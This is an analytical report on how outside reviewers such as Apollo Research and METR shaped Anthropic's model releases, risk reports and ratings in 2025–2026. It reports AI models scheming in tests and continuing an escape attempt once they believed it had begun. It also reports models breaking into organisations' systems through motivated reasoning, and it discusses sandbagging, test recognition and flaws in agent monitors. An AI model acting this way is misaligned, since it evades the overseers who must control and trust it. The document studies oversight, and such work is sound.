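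While investigating the problem, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think the omission was the sole cause, and correcting the behaviour took several changes to its training methods. Anthropic reported that the finished model very rarely followed harmful system prompts, and that when it did, a tester had usually also written the beginning of the model's replies.

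Anthropic therefore changed the model itself, whereas METR's questions about training and the search for missing transcripts had not led to changes in the models they concerned. But the reviewer's influence is least certain in this case. Anthropic doesn't say when Apollo gave its advice or when Anthropic discovered the missing dataset, so readers can't tell which came first. Even if the advice came first, Anthropic's own testing had revealed the same behaviour and could well explain the change.

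Anthropic found at least one other training error in the same assessment. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes adopted the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, because their training data included about 150,000 transcripts from the experiments without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Anthropic then trained the model to stop doing this.

Developers also usually continue training after an early snapshot, so Anthropic would probably not have released this one whatever Apollo said. Apollo's advice may still have made the repairs more urgent or more thorough. Anthropic called the increase in bad behaviour from its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning".

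Apollo's work also informed METR's later review of the 2025 sabotage report. Anthropic gave METR Apollo's private findings on the snapshot, allowed it to discuss them with Apollo, and answered its questions about the deceptive character.

#### Whether the finished model was better

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model when it published the system card. It believed, based on its own tests of similar scenarios, that the model behaved roughly like others already in use.

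After the release, Apollo Research compared the snapshot with the released model on seven tasks, as described in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. It used two types of instructions. One gave the model a goal and added a strong push, such as "Nothing else matters". The other gave the goal without the push or, in one task, gave no goal at all.

Without the push, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant reduction overall. It schemed less on five tasks and more on one. With the push, it schemed less on four tasks and more on three, and Apollo found no significant overall change.

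These results support Anthropic's claim that it had improved the model, but fit its explanation less well. If the snapshot's main fault was excessive obedience and Anthropic had corrected it, the model might have improved most where the instructions were most forceful, but Apollo found the reverse. This may be because many of the goals Apollo gave the model, such as promoting renewable energy, were harmless in themselves. Training a model to resist harmful instructions might not affect how far it goes in pursuing a harmless goal.

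Anthropic had also acknowledged that a related fault was still largely present in the finished model. If the model believed it had already begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic attributed this to the model deferring too much to earlier instructions, and had tried to correct it only very late in training.

Apollo Research's results also cast doubt on Anthropic's comparison with models already in use. In Apollo's tests, the released model schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, even after the reduction. Anthropic's comparison may still have been right for the scenarios in its own tests.

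#### What Apollo had meant by its advice

Apollo later said it was unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards the company planned to add, and it found it hard to predict real behaviour from simple invented scenarios. It described the advice as a "soft recommendation" to hold the snapshot back until Anthropic had investigated further and done more safety training. Because some people had misunderstood the original wording, Apollo published a version that explicitly asked for both steps.

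The wording affects whether Anthropic appears to have followed Apollo's advice. A reader who took the original as a warning against Opus 4 in general would conclude that Anthropic rejected it by releasing the model. Under the revised wording, Anthropic did what Apollo wanted by investigating the behaviour and training the model further before release, though its own findings had given it reason to do both.

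## What reviewers say about their time, access and freedom to publish

When Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, it did not know how Anthropic had trained the model or which safeguards the company planned to add. Reviewers often disclose limits like these. Readers can use these disclosures to identify what a review had no chance to change, though not to establish that it changed anything. Reviewers can influence only decisions that are still open and correct only evidence they have seen or asked about.

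### What dates and access can rule out

A reader needs to know when the reviewer first sent comments, when the developer finalized its conclusion, and when it released the model. Comments that arrive after release cannot have changed the release decision, although the prospect of a review might have. Late comments could still lead the developer to restrict the model, add safeguards, or train the next model differently.

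A reviewer can influence a report before the official review begins. Some of METR's staff, for example, made informal comments before 20 August 2025 that could have changed Anthropic's sabotage report.

Access also limits which errors a reviewer can find. Suppose a model passed 40% of its attempts at a dangerous task, but an analyst mistyped the figure and the developer reported 4%. A reviewer who has only the report can object that the task was badly chosen, but has little reason to doubt the number. A reviewer who can question staff might prompt them to check it. A reviewer with the raw results could recalculate the figure, and one with access to the model could run the test again.

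METR had an intermediate level of access in 2025. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the increase in effective compute between its models, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. If the estimates were wrong, METR could have helped correct them only by asking a question that led Anthropic to recheck them.

A reviewer can also know more than a list of the documents it received for a single review would suggest, because it can draw on what it learned in earlier reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, drew on material from METR's earlier review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text.

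### METR's engagements compared

METR has disclosed its terms in more detail than most evaluators, so readers can compare its engagements. The most extensive produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published it on 5 November with its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks.

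| Engagement | Dates | Status of the models or report | What METR saw | Contact with staff | Developer's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report pilot | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Opus 4 public since May; report still in draft | Unredacted draft, internal team's draft review, samples of test data | One structured interview, other calls, written answers | Check before publication; no changes |
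| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Model and report already public | Unredacted report, internal team's draft review | Written exchanges on more than two dozen points | Redaction and veto; METR reworded one issue |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March 2026; published in May | Each company's most capable internal models | The models, their raw reasoning, data on how companies used and monitored AI | Staff at four companies helped develop the process | Redaction and silent withdrawal; no right to approve the public report |
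| Misalignment section of the August Risk Report | Engaged before 15 October 2026; published on 20 October | Report public since August | Internal version of the report only | None used as evidence | Redaction and veto; no redactions |
| Assessment of AI research speed | 12 August to 29 October 2026; published on 5 November | Released and unreleased models | Private Risk Report, benchmark scores, data on training compute, headcount and AI use | About 15 interviews | Redaction, used heavily; METR's summary of the terms lists no veto |

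METR's 2025 and Opus 4.6 reviews came too late to affect the release of the models. In 2025, however, Anthropic had not finished its report, so METR could still have changed the published rating. The Opus 4.6 report was already public, so METR could have changed only a later edition.

METR's November review of the August Risk Report concerns Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, four weeks before METR's access began. METR's findings therefore came too late to affect how Anthropic handled those models in mid-July, but they could affect how Anthropic measures and reports the speed of its research from then on.

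The Frontier Risk Report was not tied to a release. METR wrote a private report for each company before it wrote the public one, so a company could have acted on METR's findings before May. A reader who looked for changes only after publication would miss any made earlier.

The engagements differed in the kind of access METR had, as well as the amount. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR could run the companies' most capable models itself. In the later assessment of research speed, it saw far more internal data but neither asked to try Anthropic's unreleased models nor was given the chance, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR could therefore check what Anthropic's figures implied, but could not test the unreleased models to confirm their scores.

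Reviewers sometimes skip a check they could have made. In 2025, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of transcripts of misbehaving AI agents. It decided against this after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the misbehaviour in the transcripts did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. This reason is plausible, but it came partly from Anthropic, whose monitors METR would have tested.

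### Too little time

Apollo Research reported having three days with OpenAI's Astra, a much tighter limit than any in the table. The short time was one reason it drew little reassurance from the model's low rates of misbehaviour.

A short test can raise a developer's estimate of risk more easily than it can lower it. Testers with three days can report a model that sabotages a task on the first day, but if it behaves well the whole time, they may not have tried the situation in which it would misbehave. OpenAI could reasonably have become more worried because of Apollo's work, but had little reason to become more confident that the model was safe.

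Reviewers with deep access can find vulnerabilities in a few weeks, though a vulnerability is easier to demonstrate than the absence of one. In March 2026, one METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, the employee discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had similar success at OpenAI in the same amount of time.

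The number of people available matters too. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, the results of the OpenAI exercise, its two reviews of the August Risk Report and its assessment of research speed. A statement from METR's side, printed in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, describes METR, other independent organisations and the developers' own safety teams as "woefully under-resourced". It mentions difficulty in running all the assessments that companies and governments request and in responding to every safety claim developers make.

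This affects what readers can infer when a reviewer doesn't object. If METR did not object to a claim in a 2026 risk report, it may have agreed with the claim or had no time to look into it. METR called its October review of the misalignment section "relatively lightweight", so a lack of objections there is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be in the 2025 review, which took more than two months.

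### The checklist of assumptions

Even a reviewer with plenty of time has to take some facts on trust. METR cannot watch a company train a model, and its conclusions could be wrong if the company did something unusual during training and didn't mention it. Near the start of the 2025 review, METR therefore gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

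The next table paraphrases some of the assumptions and gives a reason why each one matters.

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What could go wrong if it were false |
|---|---|
| No training had silently reduced an ability related to autonomy or AI research. | The model might look harmless in tests but recover the ability after a little more training. |
| The model had no undisclosed feature, such as a notebook that many copies share. | It could do more inside the company than in METR's tests. |
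| The model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it wrote. | It could plan something without leaving any text to monitor. |
| Training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour. | Harmless-looking reasoning would no longer be good evidence of harmless intentions. |
| Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and monitoring would probably have caught it. | Low scores could be deliberate. |
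| METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside Anthropic. | METR would underestimate the model. |

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. Otherwise, a company could answer every specific question truthfully and still leave out a fact METR had not thought to ask about.

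The checklist can influence a developer even if the reviewer never disputes an answer. Whoever completes it has to find out whether each assumption is true, and may discover that colleagues believed something false. The answers also record what the company believed at an early stage. In 2025, METR's follow-up to one answer led Anthropic to correct its account of how training had affected the models' written reasoning.

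#### Testing the answers

After reading Anthropic's written answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call in its internal chat for volunteers who knew about the relevant subjects. METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately and compare what they believed with the written answers. Because Anthropic did not choose the interviewees, it would have struggled to steer METR towards people who would repeat the official answer.

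METR managed only one such interview by the time it published. The value of further interviews depends on how many employees know that an answer is false. Let q be the share of suitable employees who know this and would say so. If METR interviews n of them at random, the probability that at least one reveals the problem is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each interview has a 20% chance of exposing the false answer, five interviews have a 67% chance and 15 have a 96% chance. If each has only a 5% chance, the figures for five and 15 interviews are 23% and 54%. METR held about 15 interviews in its 2026 assessment of research speed, but those interviews do not test the 2025 checklist. Volunteers are also not a random sample, and employees who know about a problem may be the least or the most willing to come forward.

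As a second way to catch false answers, METR asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to employees, so that anyone who noticed an error could object. But employees who had read the answers could no longer take part in METR's blind interviews, so it would be best to hold the interviews before sharing the checklist widely.

METR also asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. The lack of reports is reassuring only if employees knew about the policy and trusted it.

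Readers can see METR's questions but not Anthropic's answers, which METR did not have permission to publish. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Sato wrote that METR had also redacted some details of OpenAI's GPT-5 checklist from its evaluation of the model, along with some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. Someone at the company or METR could therefore discover that an answer was false without the public learning that the company had given it.

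### Vetoes and silent exits

A publication veto gives a developer some control over which reviews the public sees. Under the nondisclosure agreement for the 2025 pilot, METR had to let Anthropic check its review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, but METR's understanding that Anthropic would use the check to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's opinion, was informal.

Anthropic had a general veto over the Opus 4.6 review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made the veto much harder to use unnoticed, because journalists and other researchers could have asked why METR had announced a review and then published nothing. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them.

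Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not veto the public Frontier Risk Report, but each could withdraw without explanation at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. All four stayed to the end. Readers cannot tell whether another company joined and then left, perhaps because METR's private findings about it were worse.

METR also acknowledged that it had held back even where companies had no veto. It said its reliance on good working relationships with the companies had influenced both the silent exit option and its reluctance to challenge some redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This makes influence harder to trace, because a reader who doesn't know which company had a weakness can't check whether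 that company fixed it.

Developers can influence reviewers as well. Anthropic had a veto over the October 2026 review, and Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they made minor changes after feedback from the company. These changes clarified the wording and improved some of the methodology but did not alter the conclusions. If a review and a developer's report resemble each other more in their final versions than in their drafts, changes by the reviewer may explain some of the convergence.

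### The access terms of October 2026

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under its policy on transparency, METR has the right to tell readers whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. This is an improvement on the Frontier Risk Report, where METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported METR's main claims there were removed without a note.

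The next day, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

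Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, including details about computing power and training. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

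Reviewers who work alongside a developer's risk team have more chances to influence it but may leave fewer traces. An outsider who reads a finished draft has to put objections in writing. A reviewer working alongside the team could question a test in conversation, and the team could replace the test before anyone writes a draft. Comparing drafts would then show no change, even though the reviewer had influenced the evidence behind them.

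Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Operational independence is harder because donors cannot provide access to a company's internal data. METR acknowledges that the companies it works with give it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models.

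Anthropic also takes a risk when it opens its systems to outsiders. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and, in a second incident, had later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information, but a developer could cite such incidents as a reason to share less.

METR's review of the misalignment section appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, but METR had agreed to write it under the older ones. Readers who want to know what a review could have influenced need the terms of that engagement, because the developer's latest policy may not have applied.

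### The redactions of November 2026

METR had far more access for its assessment of research speed, but could publish much less of what it learned. It said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

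In response, METR identified the gaps as far as the agreement allowed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other redactions where they occurred in the text, though it said some were difficult to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

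That uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem. Readers could take METR's word for a simple measurement, but METR had to weigh ambiguous evidence, and another expert might have weighed it differently. Even if METR vouches that the hidden evidence exists, readers cannot judge how well METR interpreted it.

Confidential access to the August Risk Report let METR tell readers about a difference between the public and private versions. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version considered it plausible that the speed had more than doubled. Learning of this difference gave the public a better understanding of Anthropic's view, whether or not METR's review changed that view.

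In September, Cotra (2026) made a broader case against private evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that it is too early to treat evaluators as auditors, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She wrote that the field cannot develop proper standards if it relies on opaque judgements. On this view, the main purpose of publishing evidence is to let other researchers argue about what it means, and the judgement of even an honest and competent evaluator cannot replace that debate.

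Anthropic's best reply is that openness can be dangerous. Its chief executive had called for slower progress in AI, and publishing details of how the company speeds up its research could help competitors go faster. This is a serious argument for withholding technical methods, but a weaker one for withholding information that reveals only how fast Anthropic is moving. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

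In the Opus 4.6 review, METR examined Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting five passages of Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that all five redactions were justified on balance, but that Anthropic could have disclosed part of one passage with little harm. Outsiders can check redactions this way only if they can read the unredacted text.

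Heavy redaction also makes METR's influence harder to trace. If Anthropic abandons a measurement in its next report because METR showed it was misleading, a reader would normally match the change to METR's objection. The reader may miss the connection if Anthropic has redacted the evidence behind that objection.

### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment and the basis for the redactions. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne MP, signed the correspondence.

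Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland operations, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. She also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but this is little evidence that METR changed Anthropic's mind, since the private Risk Report already contained a similar estimate.

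Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that Anthropic had a case for not making the material public, but said it could still give the committee a confidential copy. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for the copy by 11 December.

With a confidential copy, the committee could check whether the redactions matched Anthropic's stated reason and whether the evidence supported METR's estimate. Like METR, it would have to keep that evidence from the public. Voters would have a second opinion on the hidden material from people whom Anthropic did not choose and who do not depend on it for future access.

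## Following criticisms from one risk report to the next

Readers without a confidential copy can still compare a developer's published reports. A review that arrives too late to change one risk conclusion may affect the next. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, and METR sent it detailed criticisms in between.

### Matching criticisms to answers

The reader first lists the reviewer's criticisms of the earlier report and writes down what would count as an answer to each. If the reviewer called a survey too small, for example, the developer could answer by surveying more people or by explaining why a small sample is enough. It is best to do this before opening the later report, because anyone looking for signs of influence in a document as long as Anthropic's August report (186 pages) will find some.

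The reader then gives each criticism one of four marks:

- Adopted: the developer did what the reviewer wanted.
- Partly adopted: the developer acknowledged the problem or did some of what the reviewer wanted.
- Absent: the developer repeated the argument without answering the criticism.
- Overtaken: the developer's conclusion no longer depends on the argument, so the criticism has lost its target.

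As with drafts, the reviewer may not have caused a change even if it exactly matches a criticism. Changes in sections the reviewer never examined give a rough idea of how much the developer would have changed anyway.

This method can detect slow responses to criticism, such as an experiment that takes months to run, which a comparison of two drafts would miss. But much more can change between reports than between drafts. Anthropic revised its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in under three weeks, while nearly six months separate the two Risk Reports. During those months, Anthropic built stronger models, changed its safety framework, and discovered that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

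### What happened to METR's criticisms

Anthropic made its February case about Opus 4.6 in two documents, a sabotage report published on 10 February and a Risk Report published two weeks later. The Risk Report had its own section on sabotage and another on automated research. METR reviewed the sabotage report in March and the Risk Report's automated research section in May.

In March, METR (2026) asked Anthropic to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests and objected that Anthropic monitored only part of its internal use of its models. In May, METR criticised the staff survey and the neglect of acceleration short of full automation.

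| METR's criticism | Mark | Passage in the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had not measured how often the model recognises tests. | Partly adopted | A limitation headed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" |
| Monitoring covered only part of internal use. | Partly adopted | An appendix on internal monitoring, including tests of the monitors and a list of "Important limitations" |
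| Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff. | Overtaken | A finding about the pace of research: faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The lowest answer was anything under 50%. | Overtaken | The same finding |
| Anthropic neglected acceleration short of full automation. | Adopted | A threshold of "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" |

All five criticisms appear in the next risk report, which suggests that the developer is responsive. But only one counts as adopted, and there is little evidence that METR was responsible for its adoption.

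#### Acceleration short of full automation

A doubling in the speed of AI progress can now cross Anthropic's threshold even if people still do much of the research. Anthropic lists this among the changes to its framework since the February report.

However, Anthropic was already using a doubling of overall progress as its benchmark in April, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that AI would have to raise its staff's productivity by roughly ten times as much as it had so far before progress doubled. METR did not publish its review until May, so the published version cannot have given Anthropic the idea. But METR had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, and that list could have given Anthropic the idea if it included this point.

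Another critic besides METR was Redwood Research, whose *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed Anthropic's April estimate. The piece argued that if everyone worked 40 times as fast, progress would be much more than twice as fast. On that view, Anthropic was closer to doubling the pace of progress than it believed.

In July, Kwa (2026) made a related argument from Anthropic's figures. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, and noted that others there disagreed. Progress may not speed up as much as output per researcher, because faster researchers may still have to wait for computing power.

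#### The staff survey

A bigger survey about replacing an entry-level researcher would not settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed the new threshold. METR's objections to the survey may have been correct without affecting Anthropic's decision to ask a different question.

METR had also recommended that Anthropic report "leading indicators", meaning evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the August report contains figures for at least one leading indicator. This matches the recommendation, but it is only weak evidence that METR influenced the report, because the term is common and any company tracking its own research speed would want such figures.

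#### Test recognition and monitoring

In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation that it may have underestimated the problem of test recognition. This warning is useful, but it falls short of the measurement METR had wanted and does not make the test results any more informative.

Anthropic discloses much more about monitoring. Its appendix covers automated checks of what models have already done, checks during training and testing, and barriers that can block an action before it happens. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's report also includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, the kind of gap METR had been worried about.

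Before METR's March review, however, Anthropic was already planning to extend its monitoring. Its 2025 sabotage report listed an automated monitor for most internal use among the company's projects. METR's criticism may have made this work more urgent, but did not start it.

#### Two other possible traces

METR's March request for direct measurements of hidden reasoning may also have influenced the August report. Anthropic devotes about nine pages of that report to defending its claim about covert capabilities, more than it gives any other top-level claim except two. That length is consistent with METR's influence, but a company with more capable models would have had reason to write those pages anyway.

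The August report also has a section on training that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to discover that it had given a wrong answer on this subject. Anthropic now includes the problem in its own list of faults, which could be a lasting effect of the 2025 review. If so, a reader who compared only the February and August reports would miss the connection.

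### Why the misalignment rating rose

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low". In August, it rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, its new name for much the same danger, "low". Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

#### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on the day of publication. The timing fits, since Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and published the report three weeks later. The period covered by the report ended on 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so the company evidently let later discoveries affect its rating.

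Anthropic's earlier account of the incidents is slightly at odds with this explanation. On 30 July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and an internet connection left open by mistake is not evidence of a model's aims. But the rating also depends on whether safeguards would prevent harm, so an operational failure could still raise it. By 31 August, Anthropic had concluded that the incidents also reflected alignment problems, including motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in a way that lets it carry on. Anthropic may have begun to take this view while finishing the report.

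Anthropic later disclosed that all four known incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which makes them weaker evidence of a widespread fault than four unrelated incidents would be. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the fourth incident when it published the new rating.

#### Stronger models

Anthropic had come close to a higher rating before it knew about the incidents. In April, it rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

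In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR still thought it probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions.

The August report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering work. A misaligned model in that position has more opportunity to cause harm than one people consult occasionally, even if its aims are no worse.

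#### A different way of making the argument

Anthropic also reorganised its argument about sabotage. Its February report began with what Anthropic expected from experience with earlier models and their training, then turned to tests of the finished model. In August, Anthropic distinguished known misalignment from misalignment it might have missed, and misalignment that affects a model in every situation from misalignment that emerges only in some. It then assessed how likely its safeguards were to prevent harm from each kind.

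Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Once a developer has written out a step as weak as the second one, it may find a "very low" risk rating harder to defend, even if the model and the facts have not changed. Writing out the steps could also have lowered the rating by showing that several separate failures would have to happen together.

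METR had criticised the reasoning in the earlier report, and its criticism could have contributed to the new structure. Anthropic's own staff could equally have decided that more capable models required a more careful argument.

#### METR's criticisms as a cause

METR's criticisms were probably not the main cause of the higher rating. METR agreed in March that the risk was very low but wanted better evidence for that rating, so Anthropic could have followed all of its advice without changing the rating. Anthropic also already had these criticisms when it assessed Mythos Preview in April, and it still rated the risk "very low".

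The August report also raised a rating that METR's spring reviews had not covered, which allows a rough comparison. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report for security specialists, Anthropic raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after finding that its filters against such weapons had not covered some uses of its models for eleven months. Anthropic can therefore raise a rating for reasons unrelated to METR.

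The rating for automated research, the subject of METR's harshest criticism, is harder to interpret. The ai.rud.is summary says it stayed at "low", though with noticeably less conviction. But METR described Anthropic's February conclusion as "very low" and its August conclusion as "low", which would be a rise of one step. If the rating stayed the same, METR's strongest objections had no visible effect on it. If it rose, either METR's criticism or the arrival of much better models could explain the change.

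#### Several causes and one boundary

Even with complete records, it might be impossible to divide credit for a changed rating among these causes, because a rating has only a few levels. Suppose a developer scores risk in points and changes its rating from "very low" to "low" at 11 points. The previous model scored 6. A stronger model adds 2 points, new incidents add 2, and a reviewer's criticisms add 1, for a total of 11.

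Without the criticisms, which contributed only one of the five extra points, the total would have been 10 and the rating would have stayed "very low". The rating would also have stayed "very low" without the incidents or without the stronger model, so one could truthfully call any of the three the reason for the change. If "low" had started at 10 points, the criticisms would not have changed the rating, even though they would have had the same effect on the developer's thinking.

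Anthropic's remark that "very low" was still plausible suggests that its August rating was close to such a boundary. If so, METR's criticisms could have affected the rating without being important enough for Anthropic to mention. A reader can conclude only that Anthropic gave the incidents as the cause, that stronger models had already been pushing the assessment upwards, and that METR probably contributed little to the rating and may have contributed nothing.

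### METR's verdicts on the August report

METR's October and November reviews came after the new ratings, so they could influence only what Anthropic did next. They also show whether METR thought its earlier criticisms had been answered.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

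That doubt matters because readers learn very little from a "low" result if the method nearly always produces one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's risk is high, and the method reports "low" for 95% of low-risk models. If it also reports "low" for 70% of high-risk models, a "low" result reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to about 8%. If it reports "low" for just 10% of high-risk models, the same result reduces the chance to about 1%.

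In the October review, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. For the criticism of monitoring, the long appendix therefore deserves its mark of "partly adopted" at best.

METR's assessment had moved from "very low" in March to "low" in October, the same change Anthropic made in August. Either organisation may have influenced the other, or they could have reached the same rating separately, since both were looking at the same stronger models and the same incidents.

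METR's reason for agreeing will also become less reliable as models improve. An argument based on limited capabilities works only while testers can find those limits, and METR had already struggled to find them in Mythos 5.

On automated research, METR accepted Anthropic's "low" rating in November but disputed its public finding that the models of mid-July had not crossed the early-warning threshold. METR said it was plausible that they had. METR's two positions are compatible because the threshold is meant to alert the company before the danger becomes serious.

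Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, went further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an article on the prospect of AI systems improving themselves, quotes Cotra as writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra was judging the situation in November, using METR's newer assessment, whereas METR's review covered the models of mid-July.

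### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public August report, Anthropic said the boost to its research from AI was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

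METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, according to the same article. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2, far below the company's threshold. Anthropic did tell the public that it was less confident than before that it had not reached a doubling, but readers could not tell how close to the threshold Anthropic believed it was.

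The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. To assess research speed, METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was a score that combines many benchmarks.

| METR's estimate for October 2026 | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 |
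| Values that would not have surprised the team | 1.3 to 3 |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Benchmark analysis under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |

A figure of 1.97 is 0.03 below the threshold, but the interval in METR's main analysis is 1.3 wide, so nobody could say with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. METR's "plausible" therefore describes the evidence better than Anthropic's "not yet".

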